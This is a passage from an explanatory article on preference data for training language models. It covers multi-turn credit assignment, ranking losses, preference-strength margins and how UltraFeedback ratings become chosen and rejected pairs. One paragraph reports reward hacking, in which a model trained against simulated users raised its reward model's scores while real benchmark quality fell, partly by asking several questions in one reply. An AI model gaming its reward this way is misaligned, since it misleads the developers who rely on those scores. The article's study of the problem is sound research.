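| REBEL on the last reply; all text from the dataset | 46.7% |
| REBEL on the last reply; the model writes that reply | 51.5% |
| REBEL on the last reply; the model writes every reply | 54.2% |
| REFUEL: any reply, scored by the finished conversation | 56.6% |

The standard conversion, in the first row, made the model worse than it was before training, as did DPO, at 45.8%. About three quarters of the improvement from the first row to the last came from letting the model write its own replies, while still training only on the last reply. The final step added 2.4 points, a small gain for a test with 500 prompts. REFUEL's advantage did appear in the later turns, as theory predicts. It won 58.6% of comparisons at turn five, when most of the other methods were below 50%, but some of them beat it at turn one.

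#### Estimating the value of each reply

Lang and colleagues start from preferences between two complete conversations, with no score for either. Their method, multi-turn preference optimization (MTPO), trains a second model to estimate how well each reply will turn out. For a reply y at point x in the conversation, Q(x, y) is the chance that the finished conversation will beat a fresh one by the same model, minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Each update then makes replies with a high Q more probable:

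new π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(αη) · π(y | x)^(1−αη) · exp(η Q(x, y))

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", π₀ is the reference model, η is the learning rate, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Lang and colleagues prove that in a simplified setting these updates converge to a model that no other model beats, once the penalty is included. This model is a version of the von Neumann winner, so MTPO can handle cyclic preferences, which a single score cannot represent. However, MTPO trains the model to win as many comparisons as possible, regardless of the margin. With the 47.5% figure from the Cambridge example, the model would learn to answer at once.

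The test was a dialogue in which a teacher had to discover how a student liked to learn, such as through discussion. Gemini Ultra, Google's large model at the time, judged which lesson was better. The better of two MTPO variants beat single-turn RLHF in 72% of comparisons with a 770-million-parameter model and in more than 90% with a 3-billion-parameter model. No humans judged the lessons, and both trained models are tiny by current standards.

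#### Weighting turns by position

Other researchers have adapted DPO itself. Once two conversations diverge, later replies have different contexts, so the constant Z(x), which cancels in ordinary DPO, may not cancel. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) introduces a loss, DMPO, that handles this by weighting the turns and correcting for the length of each conversation. As its discount factor γ approaches zero, only the first reply counts and DMPO becomes single-turn DPO. The paper describes DMPO as a good approximation, because no loss of this kind can exactly optimize the underlying objective in every changing environment.

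*DiaTool-DPO* (2025) adapts DMPO for assistants that use software tools. In some of its training pairs, the preferred conversation declines a request immediately, while the rejected one continues for several turns. This difference in length would bias training, so the method rescales the turn weights in each conversation to add up to one. In a conversation of T turns, numbered from zero, turn t gets a weight proportional to 1 − γ^(T−t). For three turns and γ = 0.9, the weights are 48%, 34% and 18%.

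These weights depend only on each reply's position. The third reply gets 18% of the credit whether it is brilliant or useless, so the method divides the credit without measuring how much each reply contributed.

#### Credit for each action of an agent

An agent that searches the web or shops online takes many steps before anyone knows whether it has succeeded. GRPO gives every token in such a sequence the same credit. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CAPO*, instead train a critic, a model that estimates from any point how well the task will go. CAPO treats each complete message from the agent, including any tool call, as one action. The credit for action t is

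Aₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …, where δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

V(sₜ) is the critic's estimate just before the action, rₜ is any immediate reward, γ is the discount factor, and λ controls how much the calculation relies on later results instead of the critic's next estimate.

Suppose the critic puts the chance of success at 0.4 at the start, 0.7 after a good search and 0.3 after a pointless one, and the third action then completes the task. With λ = 1, as in the experiments, and no discounting, each action's credit is the final result minus the estimate just before it, which gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.7. The pointless search gets the least credit, but its credit is still positive because this attempt succeeded. Over many attempts it would more often lead to failure, and its average credit would be 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4.

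CAPO then updates the agent with a version of PPO's objective, which it tries to make as large as possible:

min( wₜAₜ, clip(wₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aₜ )

The ratio wₜ measures how much the action's probability has changed since the agent generated it, and clipping limits the size of any one update. CAPO scales this ratio by the square root of the action's length so that long and short actions are clipped about equally often.

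Wang and colleagues compared CAPO with recent alternatives on a 4-billion-parameter model and averaged the results over three runs. The tasks included answering questions by searching Wikipedia (HotpotQA), doing household chores in a text-based world (ALFWorld) and shopping online (WebShop).

| Method | What receives its own credit | HotpotQA accuracy | ALFWorld success, new settings | WebShop success |
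|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Each token | 56.8% | 72.4% | 46.0% |
| GRPO | The whole attempt | 56.6% | 74.6% | 44.2% |
| GSPO | The whole attempt | 57.1% | 77.6% | 48.8% |
| GiGPO | Actions, compared across similar situations | 58.1% | 79.1% | 50.0% |
| ST-PPO | Each turn | 59.0% | 80.6% | 49.6% |
| CAPO | Each action | 64.1% | 86.6% | 58.2% |

Much of the benefit of action-level credit seems to come from discounting. With γ = 0.99, switching from tokens to actions raised the average WebShop score from 71.9 to 78.1, but without discounting it rose only from 73.7 to 74.8. This makes sense because an attempt contained about 250 tokens but only about five actions. Discounting at every token shrinks the final reward to about 8% of its size by the first token, while discounting at every action leaves about 95%.

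The critic takes up more than half of CAPO's training time, and GRPO doesn't need one. These tasks also have results that a program can check, so they don't show how well the method would work with human judgments of a conversation.

### Are good labels on the last reply enough?

It is reasonable to argue that developers need only better pairs and none of this machinery. Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this in *TurnWise*. They added invented earlier turns on related topics to ordinary single-turn prompts, keeping the original prompt as the user's last message. They then made preference pairs for the final reply, with a strong model's response as chosen and a weak model's as rejected, and added them to the DPO data for Olmo 3 7B, an open model.

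The test for this effect compared a model's reply at the end of a conversation with its reply to the same request alone. A win rate of 50% would mean the conversation did no harm. Olmo scored 35.0% without the new data and 44.2% with 20,000 extra conversations, and its single-turn performance barely changed. This gain is useful and takes little extra work, and every tool in the previous section that has room for earlier turns could store the pairs behind it.

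But the test covers only part of the problem. Each user message made sense by itself, so an earlier reply could never leave the assistant without information it needed. A stronger model had also written the earlier replies, which removes covariate shift. Graf and colleagues chose this design to isolate the final turn. Their result shows that last-reply pairs can teach a model to cope with a long context, but it can't show whether they teach a model to ask about Cambridge.

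A theoretical argument also supports last-reply labels. Lang and colleagues prove that a model can improve whole conversations by improving each reply separately, as long as the value of each reply reflects how the conversation will end. A turn-by-turn pair labeled using simulated later turns seems to meet that condition. Yet a model they trained with RLHF on such labels won only 48.5% of comparisons against one trained with RLHF on labels from a judge who saw just the two replies and estimated their effect. MTPO's better variant beat both, winning about 64% of comparisons.

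This is hard to reconcile with the gains that Zhang and colleagues found. One possible explanation, from Lang and colleagues, is that an estimate of a reply's value becomes outdated as training changes the model that has to continue the conversation. For example, a clarifying question is only worth asking if the model can use the answer. Zhang's team used a separate, fixed model to give the final answers, so their labels could not become outdated in this way.

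Good labels on the last reply therefore seem to be enough when the history is given and the reply only has to use it well. If the reply changes what happens next, its label has to take those consequences into account, and developers probably have to update the label as the model changes.

### What whole-conversation judgments cost

Christiano's raters could compare two video clips in seconds. Participants in the CollabLLM study received $10 per conversation, and each conversation took an average of 28.4 minutes, including breaks. At those rates, having a person hold two conversations and pick the better one would cost $20 and take almost an hour for a single preference. The 10,000 training pairs that Liang and colleagues used for each task would cost $200,000, and a million pairs, Lambert's example budget for preference training, would cost $20 million. Reading finished transcripts would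 be faster, but the rater would have to guess what another user wanted.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUSIC*, call human comparison of long conversations prohibitively expensive and instead generate pairs of conversations with language models. One model plays the user and another the assistant. In the rejected conversation, the assistant receives a subtly altered instruction at every turn, which makes its replies worse. They added 31,000 such pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones and trained a reward model with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. They then used it to pick the best of several replies at each of three turns. Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the resulting conversations to those produced the same way with a reward model trained without the extra pairs. However, Gemini 1.5 Pro had also generated the extra pairs, so the reward model may partly have learned Gemini's preferences.

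Nearly all the methods that look ahead depend on simulated users, which may be their greatest weakness. *DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) warns that training with unrealistic simulators produces systems that do well in simulation but poorly with real people. In its work on a mental health chatbot, language models without special training failed to reproduce the negative and resistant behavior of some real users. An assistant trained only with cooperative simulated users may learn to expect that people will always answer its questions patiently.

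Longer simulations don't stop a model from exploiting its reward either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports a run with simulated users in which the reward model's scores kept rising while scores on a separate benchmark, MindEval, rose and then fell. The model had learned, among other tricks, to ask several questions in a single reply.

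## Rankings and strength of preference

Raters can often rank several replies and say whether one is slightly or much better than another. A preference pair records only which of two replies the rater preferred, although a developer can preserve a ranking by converting it into enough pairs.

### From a ranking to pairs

Suppose a rater ranks four responses from best to worst as A, B, C, D. Four responses have 24 possible orders, so the ranking carries up to log₂(24), or about 4.6 bits of information. A comparison between two responses has only two outcomes, so it carries at most 1 bit. If a developer keeps only the pair with A chosen and D rejected, the saved data is consistent with 12 of the 24 orders and contains nothing about B or C.

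Keeping all six pairs from a ranking of four responses preserves the ranking exactly. Three are enough (A over B, B over C, C over D), because the others follow from them. Ranking information is therefore lost partly through the choice of pairs. Any library that accepts one pair per row also accepts six rows with the same prompt, but developers often don't use this option. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) notes that in many academic studies, a reward model scores several responses and the researchers keep only the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

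OpenAI kept every pair when it trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. As *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes, labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. The training set had about 33,000 prompts. For a prompt with K responses, the reward model's loss was the Bradley-Terry loss averaged over all the pairs:

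loss = −[2 / (K(K − 1))] · sum over all pairs of log σ(r(higher-ranked) − r(lower-ranked))

Without the averaging, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as one with four. Processing a prompt's pairs together also helps. If a developer writes the 36 pairs from nine responses as separate rows, the model trains on each response eight times in one pass over the data and can memorize it more easily.

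### The Plackett-Luce model

A loss can also use the ranking directly. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the rater picks the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on. The probability of each choice depends on the scores of the responses still available:

P(y₁ over y₂ over … over y_K) = product over i of exp(r(yᵢ)) / [exp(r(yᵢ)) + exp(r(yᵢ₊₁)) + … + exp(r(y_K))]

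Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so

P(A over B over C) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1) × 2.72 / (2.72 + 1) × 1 / 1 ≈ 0.67 × 0.73 × 1 ≈ 0.49

The loss is −log 0.49, or about 0.72. The reverse order, C over B over A, has a probability of 0.02. With two responses, the last fraction is again 1, so the product is exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))], which is the Bradley-Terry formula. *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (2026) similarly explains the product as requiring each response to win against everything ranked below it.

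The DPO derivation also works for rankings. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that the constant Z(x) cancels at every step of the product, so a developer can replace the scores with DPO's implicit scores and train the language model on rankings without a reward model. Researchers call this PL-DPO.

In the example, multiplying the Bradley-Terry probabilities of the three pairs gives 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.88, or about 0.47, which is close to the Plackett-Luce figure. But this calculation treats the comparisons as independent, so about 13% of the probability goes to cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which cannot occur in a ranking. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) argues that training on all the pairs is statistically less efficient because it ignores how the comparisons within a ranking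 are connected.

### Does training on rankings help?

Haldar's team tested this with five responses per prompt, from models of varying ability. They scored the responses with a reward model and kept only prompts where neighboring scores differed by at least half a point, which left 1,675 prompts for training. They trained Qwen2.5 models for the same number of steps, either with DPO on the pairs or with other methods on the rankings.

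The table shows how well each model's own probabilities put five fixed responses in the right order. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for no relationship and −1 for the reverse order.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | −0.043 | 0.439 |
| DPO on pairs | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.448 |
| PL-DPO on rankings | 0.113 | 0.047 | 0.453 |
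| f-RPO on rankings (total variation) | 0.149 | 0.129 | 0.486 |
| f-RPO on rankings (reverse KL) | 0.165 | 0.154 | 0.483 |

PL-DPO beat DPO at every size, but only by 0.005 to 0.014. The larger gains came from f-RPO, the new method, which treats training as a way to separate the distribution of higher-ranked responses from that of lower-ranked ones. "Total variation" and "reverse KL" are two ways of measuring the separation. With three responses, the total-variation loss works out to

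loss = ½ · [ −(6/9) · σ(h₁) − (1/9) · σ(h₂) + (7/9) · σ(h₃) ]

where h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the implicit scores of the best, middle and worst responses. Training pushes the best response up strongly, the middle one up slightly and the worst one down.

With only two responses to rank, f-RPO becomes a pairwise method. The comparison doesn't include that version, so it can't show how much of f-RPO's advantage comes from rankings and how much from the new loss. On the 1.5B model, both PL-DPO and f-RPO improved as the number of ranked responses grew, which is some evidence that rankings themselves help.

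Tang and Feng tested the quality of the answers a model writes. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on several kinds of feedback, and GPT-4.1 mini compared its answers with those of older GPT-4 models on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Besides DPO and Plackett-Luce, they used a Mallows model, which depends only on the order of the responses and has no place for the distances between them. If n responses are available and d of them are better than y, the probability that a rater picks y is

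P(y) = φᵈ / (1 + φ + … + φⁿ⁻¹)

where φ is between 0 and 1. With φ = 0.5 and three responses, a rater picks the best one 57% of the time, the middle one 29% and the worst one 14%.

| Loss | Feedback | AlpacaEval win rate | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | One preferred response of two | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% |
| DPO | All pairs implied by the top two | 38.5% | 33.0% | 29.6% |
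| Plackett-Luce | Best of five | 48.1% | 41.3% | 35.6% |
| Plackett-Luce | Top two of five, in order | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% |
| Mallows | One preferred response of two | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% |
| Mallows | Best of five | 51.2% | 39.2% | 36.3% |
| Mallows | Top two of five, in order | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% |

The best ranking-based method beat DPO by almost 13 points on AlpacaEval, but about 8.5 of those points came from switching to the Mallows loss while still using pairs. Adjusted for length, the total gain was less than one point, so longer answers may explain much of the unadjusted gain. The adjusted result also varied by model, rising about six points with Mistral 7B but falling more than two with Gemma 2 9B.

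DPO trained on all the implied pairs did worse than ordinary DPO, even though its training data contained the whole top-two ranking. Keeping the ranking in the data is evidently not enough if the loss uses it poorly.

Longer rankings didn't clearly help. With the Mallows loss, ranking all five responses gave an AlpacaEval win rate of 51.1%, about the same as identifying only the best one, and the differences were small compared with the sampling error. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower places are harder to order and may add noise. If the same holds for people, asking them to order the two worst responses would waste their time.

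In both studies, a reward model produced the rankings. Sorting by one score always gives a consistent order, so these results show how well models learn from consistent rankings under each loss. Human rankings would contain mistakes and disagreements, and neither study tested how much such rankings would add to human comparisons.

### How much better?

Preference pairs record slight and strong preferences alike, which is why training on them would favor the wrong reply in the Cambridge example.

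Strength of preference can also suggest which of two responses is better when nobody has compared them. If a rater strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, then B is probably better than C. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, give this as one reason to expect a reward model trained on strength to generalize better.

Meta collected this information for its Llama 2 models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), raters compared two responses and marked the preferred one "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta chose comparisons of two responses mainly to get a wider variety of prompts. It converted the judgments into chosen and rejected responses, then put the strength back through a margin m in the reward model's loss:

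loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

If the chosen response already scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, the ordinary loss is 0.31 and its gradient with respect to the score gap has size 0.27. A margin of 1 raises these to 0.69 and 0.50, so training widens the gap more strongly. Meta tried margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for the four levels of preference strength, and a larger set of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The table shows how often the helpfulness reward model scored the preferred response higher.

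| Margin | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The average gain in accuracy was half a point at most. Accuracy counts only whether the preferred response scored higher, so it would miss any improvement in the size of the gaps between scores. The margin also pushed scores toward the extremes, which may cause problems because reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO can be sensitive to changes in the distribution of rewards.

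Meta later dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the improvement diminished with scale, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The textbook describes binarization as the most common practice. Meta still collected preference strength for the models' image-understanding training, where *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes chosen and rejected responses with ratings on a seven-point scale. Raters could also correct inaccuracies in the chosen response. If the correction is an improvement, the result is a ranking of three responses, with the edited one first, but a pair can include only two of them.

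#### Ranking the comparisons themselves

A fixed margin assumes that "significantly better" means the same thing from every rater. ResponseRank assumes only that preference strengths can be compared within a group of comparisons that should be similar, such as all those by one rater. It sorts each group from the strongest preference to the weakest, then applies the Plackett-Luce model to the sorted comparisons, scoring each one by the difference between its two responses' scores.

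Suppose a rater has a clear preference in one comparison and a slight preference in another. If s₁ and s₂ are the differences between the chosen and rejected scores, the model gives this order a probability of

P = exp(s₁) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1] × exp(s₂) / [exp(s₂) + 1]

The 1 comes from an artificial last-place item with a score of 0, which pushes both differences to be positive. If s₁ is 1.7 and s₂ is 0.5, the probability is 0.42. Swapping the values lowers it to 0.17, so training favors a larger difference for the clearer preference. A group with one comparison gives exp(s) / [exp(s) + 1], which is the Bradley-Terry probability. A developer can therefore mix comparisons that have strength information with others that don't.

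Kaufmann and colleagues tested three sources of information about preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset with four judgments per comparison from a pool of 227 crowdworkers. They trained each reward model 30 times and tested it on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark.

- Agreement among the four raters improved accuracy by 3.0 points over Bradley-Terry. It also matched Bradley-Terry's final result with about 30% fewer pairs.
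- The raters' own labels, "slight" or "clear", added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.
- Response time, on the theory that people decide faster when a preference is strong, didn't help. Raters also had to answer other questions about each comparison, which may have obscured the pattern.

The agreement result is the most encouraging evidence that strength of preference matters, but measuring agreement is expensive because several people must judge each pair. Agreement also isn't quite the same as strength, since all four raters may agree about a trivial difference. Some of the gain may come from knowing which labels are reliable.

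### The case for throwing strength away

Strength labels can also make a ranking worse. Xu, Zhang and Wang prove in *When Less Is More* (2025) that reducing graded comparisons to binary ones can make it easier to recover the correct order of a set of items.

For example, suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, and each rater also reports a strength of 1 or 3, chosen at random regardless of the responses. Counting votes gives A an average lead of 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.98. Adding up the strengths gives A an average lead of 0.4, with a standard deviation of 2.2. The lead doubles but the standard deviation more than doubles, so it takes about 26% more raters to identify the winner with the same reliability.

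The proof assumes that there are no ties, that the method simply adds up votes or strengths, and that enough people compare each pair of items. In two-item simulations, binary data did better only once the number of comparisons passed a threshold. Preference datasets usually have far fewer judgments of each pair, often only one.

The most important condition is in the model of how people answer. The probability of an answer k, positive if the rater prefers the first item and negative otherwise, is proportional to

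exp( φ(sign(k) · γ) + ψ(k) )

Here γ is the true gap between the items, φ is an increasing function and ψ depends only on the size of k. The gap affects which item wins but not the reported strength. In this model the strength label is pure noise, so discarding it loses no useful information.

Meta's data suggest that, in real labels, strength of preference is related to the gap between the two responses. If it weren't, a reward model should be about equally accurate at every level of strength. Meta's model, trained without a margin, was right 79.1% of the time when raters marked a response "significantly better" and only 54.5% of the time when they were unsure.

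Xu and colleagues also tested their result on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings from 1 to 5. For each pair of films, they used 70% of the comparisons to decide which film people preferred, then tested that decision on the rest. Counting votes predicted the remaining preferences more accurately than adding up rating differences. But the test favors vote counting because it checks only which film each person preferred. If 60 people slightly prefer one film (a difference of 1) and 40 strongly prefer the other (a difference of 3), choosing the first film predicts the most preferences correctly, even though adding up the differences favors the second by 120 to 60.

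The result is still a useful warning about coarse or careless labels, and it may help explain why the "slight" and "clear" labels had so little effect in MultiPref. But it doesn't justify discarding strength labels before checking whether they are informative. Keeping them in the file takes almost no space, and a developer can binarize them later.

### Inconsistent rankings and cycles

A rater who puts four responses in order can't record a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, but one who judges all six pairs separately can. Six comparisons have 64 possible outcomes, of which 24 correspond to an order and the other 40 contain at least one cycle. Ranking therefore hides some information that separate comparisons would reveal. This is helpful if the cycle would have come from a lapse of attention, but less helpful if the rater really does have cyclic preferences, perhaps because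 each comparison draws attention to a different quality.

Rankings can still be wrong, and the same person may give a different order the next day. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* allows for uncertainty in the recorded order during training. Its method has to find the worst possible ranking under the model's current scores. That ranking always runs from the lowest score to the highest, like the 2% ranking in the three-response example, so sorting finds it without checking all 120 orders of five responses. This protects against errors in the labels but still assumes that each response has a single score.

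That assumption also fails for the three groups in the earlier example of a cycle, who ranked the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Complete rankings distinguish them from a single wavering group much better than pairs do, because only three of the six possible orders appear. But a single Plackett-Luce model still can't fit these rankings, since its best fit gives each of the six orders a probability of one in six.

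A mixture of three Plackett-Luce models could fit these rankings almost perfectly, even if the file didn't record which group each rater belonged to. *MoPLEx* (2026) fits such mixtures by alternating between estimating which cluster each ranking belongs to and updating the clusters. The main obstacle is the amount of computation, since every model in the mixture has to score every response. With three models and five responses, each step takes 15 full passes through a language model. *MoPLEx* reduces this computation by estimating the scores from gradients, and the approximation error stayed small in tests on models with up to 34 billion parameters.

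A developer who finds three groups this way has three sets of scores, and still has to decide whose preferences the assistant should follow.

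## Several criteria at once

One rater can also have conflicting preferences, because a response can be better in one respect and worse in another, as with the cautious medical answer and the shorter one described earlier. A preference pair records only which response the rater preferred overall.

The public dataset *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) shows how this happens, because its creators had each criterion rated separately and other developers then turned the ratings into pairs. The creators collected 63,967 prompts and had four language models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then rated every response from 1 to 5 on four criteria: whether it did what the prompt asked (instruction-following), got the facts right (truthfulness), admitted uncertainty where it should (honesty) and was useful (helpfulness). For each criterion, GPT-4 rated all four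 responses together and gave a reason for each rating. In a separate request, it critiqued each response on its own and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10.

The judgments in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4. In a check on 400 pairs of responses, GPT-4 agreed with individual student raters about 60% of the time on which response was better or whether they tied, and the students agreed with each other 55% to 58% of the time. The check covered only overall comparisons, so it doesn't show whether people would agree with GPT-4's ratings on a single criterion such as honesty.

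### From sixteen ratings to one pair

One UltraFeedback prompt asks for the consensus on the best time to take vitamin D supplements. Falcon-40B briefly recommends the morning or afternoon. GPT-4 suggests taking them with a meal that contains healthy fats. Llama 2 70B gives a long list of guidelines. UltraLM-13B recommends the morning or early afternoon, on the dubious grounds that the body makes more vitamin D from sunlight then.

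In the table, the instruction-following ratings are the real ones that Cui and colleagues published. The other numbers are hypothetical.

| Response from | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average | Overall score (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 6 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.75 | 7 |
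| UltraLM-13B | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4.0 | 8 |

To make a preference pair, a developer picks the best response, which is Llama 2's by average rating and UltraLM's by overall score. The developer then draws the rejected response at random from the other three. Under the average rule, the label would look the same whether the rejected response was GPT-4's, which trails by 0.25, or Falcon's, which trails by 1.25. The two rules could also give opposite labels to the same pair, Llama 2's response and UltraLM's.

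The full record has 16 ratings, each with a reason, plus four critiques and four overall scores. Training on the finished pair uses only the prompt and two of the four responses.

Hugging Face's H4 team made the best-known conversion of this kind for its chat model Zephyr. In *Zephyr* (2023), Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues explain that they drew the rejected response at random, instead of always using the worst one, to encourage diversity and make the training task harder. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes the result as having about 61,100 pairs for training and 2,000 for testing. Cui and colleagues had made 340,025 pairs from the same ratings for their own reward model, more than five per prompt. They also based a margin in the loss on the difference in score, much as Meta did for Llama 2. Their model could therefore learn from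 most of the ordering and from the size of the gaps, while Zephyr's DPO training used one comparison per prompt and ignored the size of the gap. Both versions merge the four criteria into one number.

### How much the rule matters

Argilla, a company that makes data-labeling tools, noticed while browsing the H4 version that some responses had an overall score of 10 but a scathing critique. Argilla found about 2,000 such errors, reported the bug, and made a new version, using the average of the four ratings to pick the chosen response. This changed the chosen response for about half of the prompts.

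(The two teams describe the original rule differently. Tunstall and colleagues write that they chose the response with the highest mean score, while Argilla says they used the overall score. Argilla's account fits the evidence better, because switching to averages would hardly have changed half of the choices if the H4 team had already been using them.)

The scoring errors can't explain a change this large, since 2,000 is only about 3% of the dataset. If the two rules had nothing in common, they would pick different responses 75% of the time, because there are four to choose from. A rate of 50% is closer to that than to full agreement. Ties probably account for some of the difference. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues point out in *When Data Is the Algorithm* (2025) that chosen and rejected responses in UltraFeedback sometimes have the same score, which makes the choice between them arbitrary.

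Yet changing half of the choices only modestly affected the trained models. Argilla's *Introducing Notus* presents a model trained like Zephyr but on the new labels. The model beat Zephyr on two sets of tests, including AlpacaEval, and nearly matched it on a third. Part of that gain may come from avoiding the faulty scores.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran a closer comparison with a cleaned version of the data. They used DPO to train the same 13-billion-parameter model on each of 14 datasets, and tried both rules for UltraFeedback. The table shows some of their results, scored out of 100. The average also covers factual knowledge, reasoning and coding.

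| Training data | Pairs | Truthfulness | Instruction-following | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 56.6 | 44.2 | 91.8 | 56.8 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | 60,908 | 67.6 | 51.1 | 92.1 | 60.3 |
| UltraFeedback, averaged ratings | 60,908 | 69.3 | 52.8 | 91.9 | 61.0 |
| HelpSteer, averaged ratings | 9,270 | 60.3 | 45.2 | 92.5 | 58.0 |
| HH-RLHF, human comparisons | 158,530 | 65.6 | 45.4 | 93.1 | 58.1 |
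| Chatbot Arena (2024), human votes | 34,269 | 56.7 | 50.7 | 58.1 | 51.5 |

Averaging the ratings beat the overall score by 0.7 points. Cui and colleagues found something similar with reward models, which predicted human preferences with 71.0% accuracy using averaged ratings and 69.9% using overall scores. About three quarters of that gain came from one of four tests. Asking about each criterion separately seems to produce slightly better labels, even if the developer then discards the separate answers. But GPT-4 saw all four responses together when it gave the ratings, and only one at a time when it gave the overall scores. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the side-by-side view may explain the improvement.

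The choice of rejected response can matter more. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares several ways of selecting pairs for the same prompts. A model's mean score on four benchmarks rose by 3.6 points with a rule modeled on the original dataset's, and by 11.1 points with MaxMin, which pairs a high-scoring response with a low-scoring one.

| Rule | Math (GSM8K) | Instruction-following (IFEval) | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Mean |
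|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modeled on UltraFeedback | +3.7 | −0.1 | +3.9 | +7.2 | +3.6 |
| MaxMin | +2.2 | −1.6 | +15.0 | +28.9 | +11.1 |

MaxMin had a higher benchmark average but did worse at math and at following precise instructions. This average hides a trade-off too, and a developer who cares mostly about math would prefer the first rule.

Argilla later released a version that keeps all three rejected responses for each prompt, which removes the random draw. It was easy to make because the original ratings were still public. Anyone can use those ratings to apply a different rule, which isn't possible with the pairs alone.

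### The weight behind a label

Suppose response A scores 5 for helpfulness and 2 for safety, and response B scores 3 and 5. If helpfulness has a weight of w and safety has the remaining 1 − w, then

score of A = 5w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 3w

score of B = 3w + 5(1 − w) = 5 − 2w

A wins if 2 + 3w is greater than 5 − 2w, that is, if w is above 0.6. With equal weights, B wins by 4 to 3.5. Two developers who rate the responses identically, but use weights of 0.5 and 0.7, would therefore write opposite labels. Neither label would show the weight, or even that there was a trade-off.

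More generally, if A leads by h points on helpfulness and B leads by s points on safety, A wins when

w > s / (h + s)

If the ratings stay in the file, a developer can use this formula to work backwards from the labels to the weight. If a labeler prefers A to B, w must be above 0.6. Suppose another response, C, scores 4 and 3, and the same labeler prefers B to C. The labeler would have chosen C if w were above 2/3, so w must be between 0.6 and 2/3 (ignoring exact ties). With enough comparisons, the developer could estimate the weight quite accurately. Without the ratings, the same two labels would fit almost any explanation, including a labeler who cares only about length.

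Averaging the four UltraFeedback ratings is itself a choice of weights, since it gives each criterion 25%. Instruction-following and helpfulness overlap a good deal, so roughly half of the total weight goes to usefulness. Safety is not one of the four criteria, so its direct weight is zero.

Some reasonable rules can't be expressed as a weighted average of the ratings. Suppose a developer wants the more helpful response to win unless its safety rating is below 3. A response with 5 for helpfulness and 2 for safety should then lose to one with 1 and 3, which requires w, the weight on helpfulness, to be below 0.2 (safety gets 1 − w). But a response with 5 and 3 should beat one with 3 and 5, which requires w to be above 0.5, so no weight satisfies both. A different kind of single score could still represent the rule, for example by subtracting 100 points from any response with a safety rating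 below 3.

### Do the labels favor helpfulness over safety?

*Helpful or Safe?*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that UltraFeedback's pairs contain a hidden choice of this kind. The researchers scored both responses in 500 randomly selected pairs with three reward models to see how often each model gave the chosen response the higher score.

| Scorer | Agreement with the labels |
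|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, a general reward model | 73.0% |
| ArmoRM-8B, combined score | 74.6% |
| ArmoRM-8B, safety score only | 45.2% |

ArmoRM predicts separate scores for many criteria and then combines them. The last two rows therefore come from the same model and differ in which of its scores they include.

The general scorers' level of agreement is normal for this kind of data. Djuhera and colleagues tested UltraFeedback and three similar datasets with another reward model, which agreed with 70% to 80% of the labels. Since a general scorer typically disagrees with about a quarter of the labels, disagreement at that rate is not evidence of a conflict over safety.

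The safety result is harder to interpret. The safety scorer agreed with 226 of the 500 labels (45%), while random guessing would agree with about 250. A gap that large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time, so the labels probably lean slightly against the scorer. But the lean is small, because agreement would be far below 45% if the labels systematically favored the less safe response.

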